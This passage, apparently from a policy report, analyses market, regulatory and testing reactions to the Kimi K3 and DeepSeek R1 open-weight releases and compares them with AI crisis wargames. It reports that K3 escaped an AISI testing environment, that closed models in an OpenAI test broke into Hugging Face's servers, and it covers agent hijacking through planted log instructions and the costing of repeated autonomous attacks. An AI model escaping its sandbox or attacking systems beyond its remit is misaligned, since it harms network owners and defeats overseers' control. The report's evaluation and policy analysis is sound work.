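|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | −28% | 17 July | Vedomosti |
| MiniMax | −16% | 17 July | Vedomosti |
| SoftBank | about −9% | 17 July | Vedomosti |
| TSMC | −7% | 17 July | IBTimes Australia |
| TSMC, US-listed shares | −2.8% | 17 July | VietTimes |
| Asian chip index | more than −6% | 17 July | Vedomosti |
| Nvidia | −2.2% | 17 July | CNA |
| SOX semiconductor index | −1.6% | 17 July | CNA |
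| S&P 500 | −1.0% | 17 July | VietTimes |
| SMIC | up to +5.4% during the day | 20 July | *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* |

Nvidia's shares fell by a total of 4.6% around the launch, and about half of that fall came on 17 July. In the R1 sell-off, they had lost 17% in one day. Meta's shares, which had risen during that sell-off, fell by more than 2.4%.

VietTimes attributes one explanation of the link between K3 and the chipmakers to a managing director at the bank Union Bancaire Privée. American companies might switch to cheaper Chinese models, which would reduce demand for those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The two developers would then invest less, and orders for AI processors would fall. Each step is plausible, but much could happen differently, as it did after R1.

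Chip shares were already in trouble when K3 appeared that Thursday. The SOX index lost about 10% that week but only 1.6% on the Friday, so it must have been down by more than 8% at Thursday's close. CNA mentions profit-taking after a long rally, investors who had borrowed too much to buy chip shares, and a report that Google's next flagship model was months late. ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) attributed Friday's fall to TSMC's plan to spend more than expected on new capacity, and to fears of higher interest rates, which would make data centres more expensive to finance. It did not mention K3.

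The losses at rival AI developers are easier to connect to K3. Z.AI lost more than a quarter of its value in a day and, according to Schick's *Kimi K3*, almost 40% over two trading days. Profit-taking in chip shares hardly explains this. Investors had regarded Z.AI as China's leading open-source developer, and it now faced a stronger model that would soon be free to download.

OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares. Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the broker IG, said K3 had cut estimates of their combined value by $314 billion. Nobody traded at those prices, so the figure deserves less weight than Nvidia's recorded loss of $589 billion in market value over R1. The share price of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, is better evidence that investors expected closed developers to suffer.

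Chinese chipmakers gained because investors expected more competition between AI developers to increase spending on Chinese hardware. Schick also names the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung as likely winners, since a model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs a lot of memory. Both expectations are hard to reconcile with the fear that K3 would reduce demand for computing. After R1, it seemed that good AI might need fewer processors, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 to run K3.

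K3 was also much less of a bargain than R1. Moonshot charges $15 for a million output tokens, nearly seven times R1's launch price. A fund manager quoted by Vedomosti, who had used K3, said it cost about half as much as Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. R1 had cost about 1/27 as much as o1-preview. An expert quoted by Semafor called K3 an attempt to get rid of the stereotype that Chinese models are a cheap alternative.

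Surprise may also have played a smaller part. VietTimes quotes a French fund manager who rejected the label "DeepSeek 2.0" because investors had expected Chinese models to keep improving.

Any separate effect of the weights' release on share prices is hard to find. In the week of 27 July, the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT rose 466% on its first day of trading. Shares in ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, fell on a report about a Chinese competitor, according to Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage*. The day the weights appear is therefore probably the wrong day for an exercise to have share prices fall.

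### What the official testers found

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before the model's weights. It covers only cyberattacks and concludes that K3 was significantly weaker than the best American models but stronger than GLM-5.2.

The first test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records how far the model gets towards a working attack. The stages progress from early ones, such as crashing the program, to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 24%. K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

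The second test used the 32-step simulated network on which AISI had already tried GLM-5.2. The network has about 20 machines.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full attacks completed | Not given | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

The single success may matter more than the average. An attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If K3 really succeeds one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

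1 − 0.9ⁿ

Seven attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success, and 22 give a 90% chance. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for input its system has recently processed and stored, and $3 per million for other input. If 90% of the tokens were stored input, 9% new input and 1% output, a full-length attempt would cost about $69, and 22 would cost about $1,500.

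This estimate is rough, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network also has no defenders, and its designers deliberately included a route for an attacker. Attempts that would set off alarms carry no penalty, whereas the operators of a real network might notice an intruder long before the 22nd attempt. AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone directs it to and gives it network access.

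K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the main protections on the American closed models to measure their full capabilities. This is the right comparison for a model about to become downloadable, because users can remove protections from their own copy. But it does not show how much help an ordinary criminal can get. Someone with a standard account might get less help with an attack from a stronger American model than from K3.

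The testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. The weights had not been published, so the testers also could not retrain the model to find out what a skilled team might add to its abilities.

Ding and Anderson also report that K3 broke out of one of AISI's testing environments, although it did not then attack other companies' websites. Moonshot had warned at launch that K3 could show "excessive proactiveness" and make unexpected decisions on users' behalf. It advised users who needed the model to stay within limits to state them explicitly. It is unclear whether the escape had the same cause, but an exercise should allow for a downloaded model that does more than its user intended.

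### Whether 72 hours is enough

A month before K3 appeared, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), which recommends that the US Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Remler complains that the department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June, and that its reports came out weeks or months after the models were released, even when the technical work was finished.

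K3 shows that "release" needs to be defined first. If the deadline is counted from when the model became available through its developer's service, the assessment was due on 19 July and was four days late. If it is counted from when the weights were published, the assessment was due on 30 July and was a week early. The second definition would suit a developer like Moonshot, which announced its plans, but would be less useful for a company that publishes without notice, because thousands of people could have copies before the testers had finished.

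A three-day deadline would also force the testers to choose which tests to run. A week was enough for two tests on K3, both about hacking. Testing for help with biological weapons, or retraining the model to see what an attacker could add, would take longer. A department could meet the deadline with a short warning and follow it with a fuller report, much as AISI and CAISI updated theirs in August. But if the first version was reassuring, officials might still believe it after the testers had corrected it.

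Remler also wants governments to judge Chinese models by what they can do, instead of by how far they trail American ones. By that standard, the headline that K3 was "significantly below" the frontier is the wrong one. A small company whose network K3 can break into is no safer because another model scores higher. Relative rankings still help in deciding how much a release adds to existing risk, since four closed models could already complete the same attack. But K3 would soon be available without any provider monitoring its users.

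The proposal is mainly about information. The other five recommendations are cyber alerts from the government's cybersecurity agency, testing standards for cloud companies that host untrusted models, classified tests by the Energy Department, monthly meetings with allies and twice-yearly reports on Chinese AI. Remler describes Chinese models as a serious threat, but none of the six recommendations is a ban.

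### Recorded attacks and a recorded defence

The clearest public evidence of misuse in 2026 is CrowdStrike's October report of attacks that used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson add that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them on their own machines and adjust them, and that DeepSeek's have been particularly popular.

The finding shows that hackers use these models in real attacks. But the number of countries is a poor measure of added harm, because criminals attacked organisations all over the world before they had AI. Estimating the added harm would require knowing which steps the model performed and whether the hackers could have done the same with a closed model or ordinary tools. It would also require knowing whether they ran private copies or used DeepSeek's own service, where the company could close their accounts.

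CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, which gives it a reason to publicise them, but it also signed the industry letter against restricting open models.

The best-documented defensive use is by Hugging Face, whose team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines when commercial models refused to examine its attack logs in July. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. Permissive safeguards on hacking are useful to attackers, but in this case they also helped the victim investigate the attack.

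CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. A defender who runs the model benefits from its resistance to hijacking, because malicious instructions hidden in a log file could otherwise take control of it. Jailbreak resistance does little to restrain an attacker who has a private copy.

Neither case settles whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. The attacks affected more victims, but the defence is much better described. Closed models can't be treated as a harmless baseline either, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outside websites that summer. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), written days before the weights came out, criticises Washington and Beijing for arguing about "whose models we should use" when the more important news was what a model had done.

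### What Washington did and what it considered

The strongest American restriction of the summer was the June licence requirement that led Anthropic, an American company, to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. The requirement took effect at once because Anthropic alone controlled every account.

Washington had no such leverage over Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused the company of using distillation to copy an American model, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*. The argument over a ban was still going on when the weights appeared, Feng (2026) reported the next day in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. Remler had noted in June that the United States had not sanctioned any Chinese AI developer since 2024.

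| Measure | Aimed at | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement, June 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Imposed |
| Joint assessment of K3, July 2026 | Public information about K3 | Published, with no binding effect |
| Trade restrictions | Moonshot | Reportedly under consideration |
| Legal liability | American hosts of Chinese models | Reportedly under consideration |
| Senator Hawley's import ban, January 2025 | AI technology developed in China | Introduced as a bill |
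| Assessments within 72 hours | The US Commerce Department | Proposed by a think tank |
| Chinese export ban, October 2026 | Chinese developers | Draft |

The licence requirement was the only measure in the table that bound a developer. The two cases differ more in how far the model could be controlled than in how dangerous it was. Fable 5 was the better model by Moonshot's account, but Anthropic could monitor its users and showed that it could switch the model off. K3 was weaker, but it would soon be beyond anyone's control.

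The June order may also have made K3 more attractive to foreign companies, though only to those that could run it or find a host. The order worried American companies too. In *Open letters about AI development*, an account of the summer's campaigns, the software developer Willison (2026) considers it reasonable to fear limits on open models "given what happened to Claude Fable 5".

### The industry letter

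Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), started with about 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and Palantir. It had 235 by 2 August, according to Willison.

The signatories argue that open weights let small companies and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for routine work. Customers can also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models create "single points of failure". They ask the government to pay for shared training resources, widen access to computing power and avoid premature restrictions.

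They admit that developers cannot control published weights, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They propose basing protections on "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for a product its maker can recall, but thousands of people may already have an open-weight model when the first proof of harm appears. The rule therefore works only for harms small enough to learn from.

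The comparison with open-source software has a similar weakness. Programmers can read source code, find the faulty line and publish a correction, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion parameters in this way. Although researchers can test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one, finding a problem does not repair the copies already in use.

Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia and AMD sell the processors that run them, and Together AI and Fireworks AI host them. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had not signed, would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google later signed, which makes it harder to divide the companies simply into open and closed. Anthropic was still not on the August list.

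The letter also defends distillation as an ordinary technique and asks the government to pursue unlawful copying through targeted laws. In light of Kratsios's accusation about K3, this means the signatories could support action against Moonshot if it broke an American developer's terms, without accepting limits on open weights or on distillation itself.

But they never mention China or Kimi. They argue for a strong American supply of open models, and a government could accept much of that argument while banning Chinese models. A ban would strengthen some of their arguments, since American developers would have fewer free competitors, but weaken others, because customers would lose some of the best open models available.

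### Would a ban work?

A ban could forbid government agencies to use Chinese open models, forbid American cloud companies to host them, or make it illegal for anyone in the country to download them. The evidence supports these options to very different degrees.

The narrowest version, a rule for government agencies and essential services, has the best case. Remler argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Communist Party leverage and builds security weaknesses into other countries' systems, even if Beijing does nothing. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack supports the claim about security. The rule would address this directly, and officials could enforce it through procurement. Agencies would still need an alternative they could run on their own machines.

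A ban on hosting would reach many more people. K3 is too large for most companies to run themselves, so most American companies would use it through American hosts. If those hosts faced legal liability, many would probably drop the model. Supporters could call the ban a fair response to distillation, arguing that a developer that copies a rival's work should not also win the rival's market.

It would do less to stop attackers, who could use hosts abroad. Feng reports that Alibaba's cloud business had already made K3 compatible with a system built on its own chips, and that a platform using Huawei's processors had also been adapted. American pressure on cloud companies and chip suppliers would have little effect on a service in China that runs on Chinese hardware, though Beijing could restrict such a service.

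A ban on downloads would be least effective against the most dangerous users. Hackers who already break the law would ignore it and copies would remain outside the United States, while law-abiding security teams would comply. If such a ban had covered GLM-5.2 in July, Hugging Face's investigators would have needed another open model or a commercial provider willing to lift its restrictions during the investigation.

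Supporters might answer that a ban is aimed at the next model, since fewer Chinese developers may publish if they expect to lose the American market whenever they do. That could deter a company that wants American customers, but it would have less influence on one that publishes to win users in Asia, Africa and Latin America, where Xi was offering cooperation on AI that same month. Lichtenberg points out that Xi's speech had already let China claim to be the defender of openness. An American ban would strengthen that claim.

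Banning Chinese models would also protect the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. Investors who worry about the cost of data centres may welcome that, but companies that pay for AI may not. Semafor cites a Bloomberg columnist who thought China's progress could be a "gift" to American developers, because they can use it to argue against regulation of their own models.

On the evidence from 2026, a general ban looks hard to justify as a way to prevent cyberattacks. There is a stronger case for limiting Chinese models in sensitive government systems and for testing new models quickly. Both judgements might change for a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. A ban would still not remove copies that people had already downloaded, but even a modest reduction in access might then outweigh the ban's serious drawbacks.

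## Simulated and observed reactions compared

R1 and K3 come closest to testing the exercises, but no exercise was about either model. Military wargamers had a similar problem when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because RAND had spent years simulating a Russian attack on other countries.

### How RAND checked its Russia games

Shlapak and Johnson (2016), in *Rethinking Russia's Threat to NATO*, describe games from 2014 and 2015 in which Russian forces could reach the capitals of Estonia and Latvia in less than 60 hours. RAND concluded that NATO needed an armoured force of several brigades to deter such an attack.

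The Russian army did much worse in Ukraine than in RAND's wargames. In mid-2022, RAND researchers who had all helped to design or run games about Russia met to discuss why. They compared the games with the war on the balance of forces, Moscow's preparations, supplies, equipment and training, the length of the fighting, and NATO's conduct (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023, *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*).

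Some of the differences arose because the Baltic games simulated a different war from the one in Ukraine. In the games, Russian troops greatly outnumbered the defenders. In Ukraine, Moscow expected resistance to collapse and did not prepare for a hard fight, whereas RAND's designers had assumed that it would prepare more seriously for a war against NATO. The invasion of Ukraine does not show that this assumption was wrong, and Gentile and colleagues warn against expecting Moscow to make the same mistake in its next war.

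Other differences do cast doubt on the games' results, because they reflect weaknesses that would have mattered in Estonia too. Russia had trouble supplying its army from very early on, which makes it doubtful that it could have sustained a dash to the Baltic capitals. Its troops were also less well equipped and trained than the researchers had expected.

The seriousness of a mistake depends on the game's purpose. If NATO wants to know how large a force it needs, overrating the Russian army is safer than underrating it, though NATO may pay for brigades it doesn't need. The same mistake would be worse in a game meant to forecast how long Ukraine could hold out. Gentile and colleagues recommend that designers clearly explain the reasons for their assumptions and why they matter, so that later users of the results learn appropriate lessons.

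However, the reviewers were judging their own work. *In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016) had defended the Baltic games against a critic, and two of the four people who wrote it, Mueller and Ochmanek, also worked on the review.

A game about the war that actually follows can match events much more closely. In the two weeks before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Marine Corps University ran a four-day game about the invasion's first days. According to War on the Rocks' *The Wargame Before the War*, the final position looked very much like the real one, with two major differences. But a close match can also make a game look better than it is. In *Ukraine War Game Reflection*, Kenwick (2024) describes playing a later game about the invasion in which the built-in assumptions largely determined the likely outcomes. Such a game would match events whenever its designers'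 assumptions were right, whatever the players did.

### The exercises beside R1 and K3

In the table, "not represented" means that the organisers left the matter out, which is different from getting it wrong.

| Matter | Exercises and scenarios | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | None for the European cabinets; hours to months in ChinaTalk's scenarios | Markets reacted a week after the weights appeared | 11 days between launch and weights | Differed for K3, unclear for R1 |
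| First mover | Usually criminals, rogue agents or a rival state | App users, then investors | Investors, then official testers | Differed |
| Market effect | No part of the crisis exercises' published findings; a wide correction in GO-Science's Open Frontier | Nvidia −17% in a day | Nvidia −4.6%, Z.AI −28% in a day | Not represented in the crisis exercises; same direction as Open Frontier |
| Security effect | Large attacks, in one case a pandemic | Hackers later used a DeepSeek model in 14 countries | One full simulated attack in ten attempts | Cyber misuse agreed in kind, differed in scale |
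| Regulatory action | Officials wanted thresholds and independent testing | Limits on the app and on official devices | Official tests before the weights appeared; trade measures under discussion | Agreed on testing, otherwise differed |
| Role of companies | Mostly developers for governments to press or support | OpenAI cut prices; other firms adopted DeepSeek | Companies campaigned for open weights | Lobbying by users not represented |
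| Conduct of the releasing country | No player in the crisis exercises; three branches in ChinaTalk's scenarios | No new restriction recorded | Draft export ban in October | Agreed in part with ChinaTalk, otherwise not represented |

The clearest similarity between the simulated and observed reactions is that governments lacked agreed criteria for when to act. The officials in the European exercises lost time because nobody had decided beforehand what would count as a national crisis. In February 2026, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. Nine months later, Tse and colleagues still saw no consensus on how to manage the risks of open-weight models. AISI and CAISI could measure some of K3's abilities within a week, but no government had said which result would make it act.

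Other mismatches may arise only because the simulated models were stronger than the real ones. FlowGPT's rival was as capable as the model that had already caused a national crisis, and ChinaTalk's GLM 6 equalled Mythos, whereas K3 was well behind the best American models in AISI and CAISI's tests. Crisis exercises explore what officials might do if a model is dangerous enough to cause a national emergency. R1 and K3 did not cause one, so the reactions to them are little evidence of how a cabinet would behave in one, just as the war in Ukraine could not show how Russia would prepare to fight NATO.

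K3 was weaker than the simulated models, which explains some of the differences in the table better than others. A stronger model would probably have led to more attacks and faster regulation. Washington did act quickly against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it also had a company it could give orders to. But K3 did not have to be dangerous for investors to sell shares or for companies to defend their supply of free models, and both would presumably care at least as much about a stronger model. It is therefore fairer to criticise the exercises for leaving out companies and markets than for simulating a catastrophe that did not happen.

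### Harm first, or prices first

Most of the crisis exercises open with damage or lead to it quickly, though Two Moonshots does not. R1 and K3 first became public issues through app downloads, falling share prices and arguments about bans.

The difference between simulated and observed reactions comes partly from the choice of cases. An organiser with two hours needs an opening event serious enough to convene the cabinet, and a fall in Nvidia's shares may not be. A real crisis did begin with visible harm in July 2026, when AI agents running on closed models in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's servers. The openings of the exercises resemble that incident more than either open release.

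However, an exercise that starts after attacks have begun cannot show how players would have used 11 days' notice. They might have asked hospitals to patch their systems, tested the model or argued about whether to do anything.

### Which companies take part

Real companies join government exercises. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a US tabletop exercise, held at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, about a cyberattack on an AI-enabled system. In February 2025, three weeks after R1's release, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI used a scenario with a fictional airport, an AI supplier and a company called Novatrade Capital. ANSSI's *AI & CYBER* (2025) lists Novatrade Capital as a victim of opportunistic attackers. In Intelligence Rising, teams play AI developers.

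Some of the exercises include companies, but not companies that have a stake in open-weight models and want to keep them available, as many signatories of the July 2026 open letter do. A company that appears only as a victim or an expert adviser has no occasion to lobby the cabinet.

The omission matters most when people use the results to decide whether to permit open release. *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (Heath, 2023) warns against reusing combat games to study political questions such as deterrence, because the two need very different information. Similarly, an exercise about stopping cyberattacks gives players the information they need to protect a hospital, but not to weigh the hospital's own use of the model.

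### Proposals and laws

After both releases, American politicians and officials considered tougher restrictions, such as Hawley's import ban, than any they enacted against the two models. Governments were slower to restrict the weights than the related services and uses they could control. Within about a month of R1's release, five governments, from Italy to Texas, had acted against the app, the online service or its use on official devices.

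Observed reactions are hard to compare with those in the exercises, because RAND's players only recommend measures to a president and do not have to get a bill through Congress or defend an order in court. League and Dawson also think that games give players a strong bias towards action that real decision-makers do not share. If so, a designer should let players choose to wait and gather information, and should make any stronger move use up time and political support.

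### What Beijing changed

None of the crisis exercises had a player for the releasing country's government. The claim that this country tightened its own rules is partly right, but as of November 2026 the Commerce Ministry's export ban was still a draft, and much of the visible tightening had come from developers that weakened or withheld their models.

Beijing already had experience regulating model releases. In July 2026, Matt Sheehan recalled on ChinaTalk's podcast that Chinese companies had held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and handled the first approvals. Developers still had to file test results with the internet regulator and give it access to the model. The regulator had also just made MiniMax add safeguards against writing malicious code. That was before K3's weights were public, so it was not a response to their release.

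Two predictions from the podcast can also be compared with the October draft. Sheehan doubted that Beijing would restrict open models widely, because it benefited from presenting itself as more open than Washington. He expected developers to publish models after security checks. The host, Jordan Schneider, thought that Chinese officials would not let anyone in the world use a Chinese model to hack China. The draft moved towards Schneider's position, but its limits mainly concerned certain capabilities, and a final version might still allow publication after the checks Sheehan expected. An exercise with either man playing Beijing would have produced a different Chinese policy.

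### Criticisms of the method

RAND Europe's exercise had three sessions and Robot Insurgency had four runs. Suppose that something happens in every one of n sessions. At the usual 95% confidence level, the lowest true frequency that fits this result is

0.05^(1/n)

The figure is 37% with three sessions, 47% with four and 74% with ten. An issue that dominated all three European sessions might therefore come up in fewer than half of the cabinets one could assemble. The formula assumes that the sessions are independent and the players similar.

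A defender can reply that nobody should use these exercises to estimate frequencies. Panda and Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that much of the value of a game played once or twice lies in how and why players reach their decisions. This is a good defence of exploratory exercises, since one session can be enough to reveal a gap in a government's powers, but it fails once an organiser writes that officials "prefer" one policy to another.

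The lack of the control sessions that Goldblum and Reddie recommend is harder to excuse. Control groups cost money and take up senior officials' time, but other wargamers have managed to run them. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that CSIS designed as a randomised controlled trial. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the organisers varied what the players knew about a rival power's use of AI.

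Critics can also point out that the players usually come from one country. RAND's committees advise an American president, and each European cabinet represented a single state. That is reasonable if the aim is to prepare one government, but it leaves the organisers to invent how other countries would behave. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* explains how hard it is to recruit Chinese or Russian nationals with government connections, and suggests AI players instead. Specialists could also fill these roles, but since Sheehan and Schneider disagreed, an organiser should use several and vary who plays Beijing between sessions.

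### Organisers who write the consequences

The adjudicator of a wargame decides what each move achieves, and so has more power over the story than any player. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) takes up the wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin's argument that the adjudicator is the "dominant player" and that analysts should study the adjudicator's behaviour like everyone else's.

Epstein measured how much this can matter in nine games about the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The games had seven roles, among them the laboratory, the platform, the regulator and rival laboratories. Scripts supplied all 378 of their actions, so only the rulings could vary. For each action, the adjudicator set a target number and a 20-sided die decided whether it succeeded. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and compared several methods:

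- a rulebook set the target;
- an AI judge could adjust the rulebook's target;
- an AI judge set the target alone;
- a panel of four AI judges set it together.

When the same judge ruled on the same actions again, 3% to 6% of the outcomes changed if it was adjusting the rulebook's number, and 14% to 16% changed if it decided freely. If ten rulings decide how an exercise ends and each has a 15% chance of changing, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. With a 5% chance each, it is 40%.

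The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled out. One of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings.

Epstein's preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and Epstein belongs to the project that runs the exercise. The judges were AI systems, so human experts may be more or less consistent. The study measures whether the rulings are consistent, not whether they are right, and a rulebook that always underestimates hospitals would still give consistent rulings.

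RAND's exercises have a simpler problem, because the second briefing is the same whatever the players recommend. The second turn therefore cannot show whether a first recommendation would have worked, though organisers can reply that a fixed briefing makes the discussions easier to compare. Wargaming handbooks suggest remedies that suit either form, such as recording the reason for every ruling, rotating adjudicators and asking outsiders to attack the assumptions.

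### Language models as players

AI players could make it affordable to run an exercise many times. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and classifies them partly by how much creative freedom players and adjudicators had. It reports that military organisations already use language models in games where players describe their moves in ordinary words. Exercises about open-weight releases often need that freedom, because a fixed menu of moves would leave out responses the designer had not thought of.

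In League and Dawson's simulated border crisis, the AI players went to nuclear war only in the version that gave one side a goal instead of letting it choose its own. They contrast this with a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, which they say found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) instead gives 95% as the share of crises in which the models threatened nuclear strikes.

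If the university's description is right, League and Dawson's own players carried out nuclear demonstrations in the first version, so the two studies disagree less than they suggest. The games had different goals, and only Payne gave the models a menu of moves. To find out which difference mattered, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed version of a model, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately.

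In an open-weight exercise, an AI player in Moonshot's role might publish the weights almost every time if told to "win foreign customers", but withhold them if told to "protect the company's income". A designer who then reports that "the company chose to publish" would be describing an effect of the prompt.

League and Dawson also list weaknesses of the models themselves, five of which are in the table. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations, not results.

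| Weakness | What could go wrong in an open-weight game |
|---|---|
| Bias from the model's design or training data | The player favours or opposes publication in every run |
| Invented facts, especially in long games | The player relies on a law or a safeguard that does not exist |
| Sensitivity to the wording of prompts | "Release" and "proliferation" lead to different policies |
| Inconsistent or falsely reported reasoning | The player's stated reason for a move does not explain it |
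| Poor long-term memory | The player orders the recall of weights that are already online |

More runs measure a model's behaviour more precisely but do not remove a bias, because every copy of the model shares it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that, in simulated races to develop AI, models could recall the rules and still lose track of the state of the game. Presenting the same game in a different but equivalent form could also change their later choices. The tested models showed no common strategy, so one model cannot represent the others, let alone a group of officials.

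Researchers are testing whether an AI can play a foreign state. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game about an Arctic crisis, in which NATO defence attachés faced an adversary played by AI. The language of the prompt may matter when an AI plays Beijing. League and Dawson cite research showing that models give more regime-friendly answers when prompted in the language of a country that tightly controls its press.

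Open-weight models can be stored locally, which League and Dawson want so that a developer cannot update the model halfway through a study. Local storage also helps with classified scenarios, but it may rule out the most capable models, which officials might actually use.

### One crisis with a closed and an open model

A better exercise would give randomly assigned groups of officials the same crisis and change only whether the model's weights are public. It would also vary the order in which the groups see the open-weight and closed-weight versions.

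| Groups | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Four | Closed model | Equally capable open-weight model |
| Four | Open-weight model | Equally capable closed model |

Both models would come from foreign companies without state funding and start with equally weak safeguards. The organisers would state the capability as a test result, for example six full attacks in ten attempts on AISI's simulated network. They could later repeat the exercise with K3's result of one in ten, which would make the simulated reactions easier to compare with real events.

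Each session could have 13 players, with six in the cabinet. The others would play the model's developer, a cloud company, a rival developer, a hospital network that uses the model, a criminal group, and the releasing country's commerce ministry and internet regulator. All of them could lobby, bargain or change their products. The session would run as follows:

1. The developer announces the model and says that access will open in 11 days, through published weights in one version and through its own service in the other.
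2. Share prices fall by the same amount in both versions, and the players decide how to use the notice period.
3. Access opens, and the criminals and the hospitals start to use the model if they have the staff and money to do so.
4. An adjudicator rules on each move from a rulebook and may adjust the odds only with a written reason. A colleague later rules on the same moves without seeing the original decisions.
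5. The second model appears, and the players go through the same steps again.

The organisers should decide beforehand which reactions to record, such as whether the cabinet tries to restrict the model by the end of the first turn, how much it spends on defence, and whether it contacts the releasing government. Notetakers would also record the players' reasons.

The first turn gives the cleanest comparison because no group has yet encountered the other kind of model. Suppose all four groups with the open-weight model try to restrict it and none of the other four restrict theirs. Eight groups can be divided into two sets of four in 70 ways, so if openness made no difference, a split this complete in either direction would have a 2 in 70 chance, or about 3%. With only six groups, the chance would be 10%, which is too high to rule out luck.

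Eight sessions would need 104 players, fewer than the 119 who took part in Viral Uplift, but would reveal only a very large effect. If 80% of cabinets tried to restrict an open-weight model and 30% a closed one, the organisers would need roughly 24 to 32 sessions for a good chance of detecting the difference. AI players could run the game hundreds of times beforehand, so that the designers can find loopholes and unclear rules without using up officials' time.

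A sponsor who cannot run both turns should drop the second and keep the closed-model groups. The sponsor would learn more about the effect of openness from four sessions with an open-weight model and four with a closed one than from eight sessions in which every cabinet faces the same open release.
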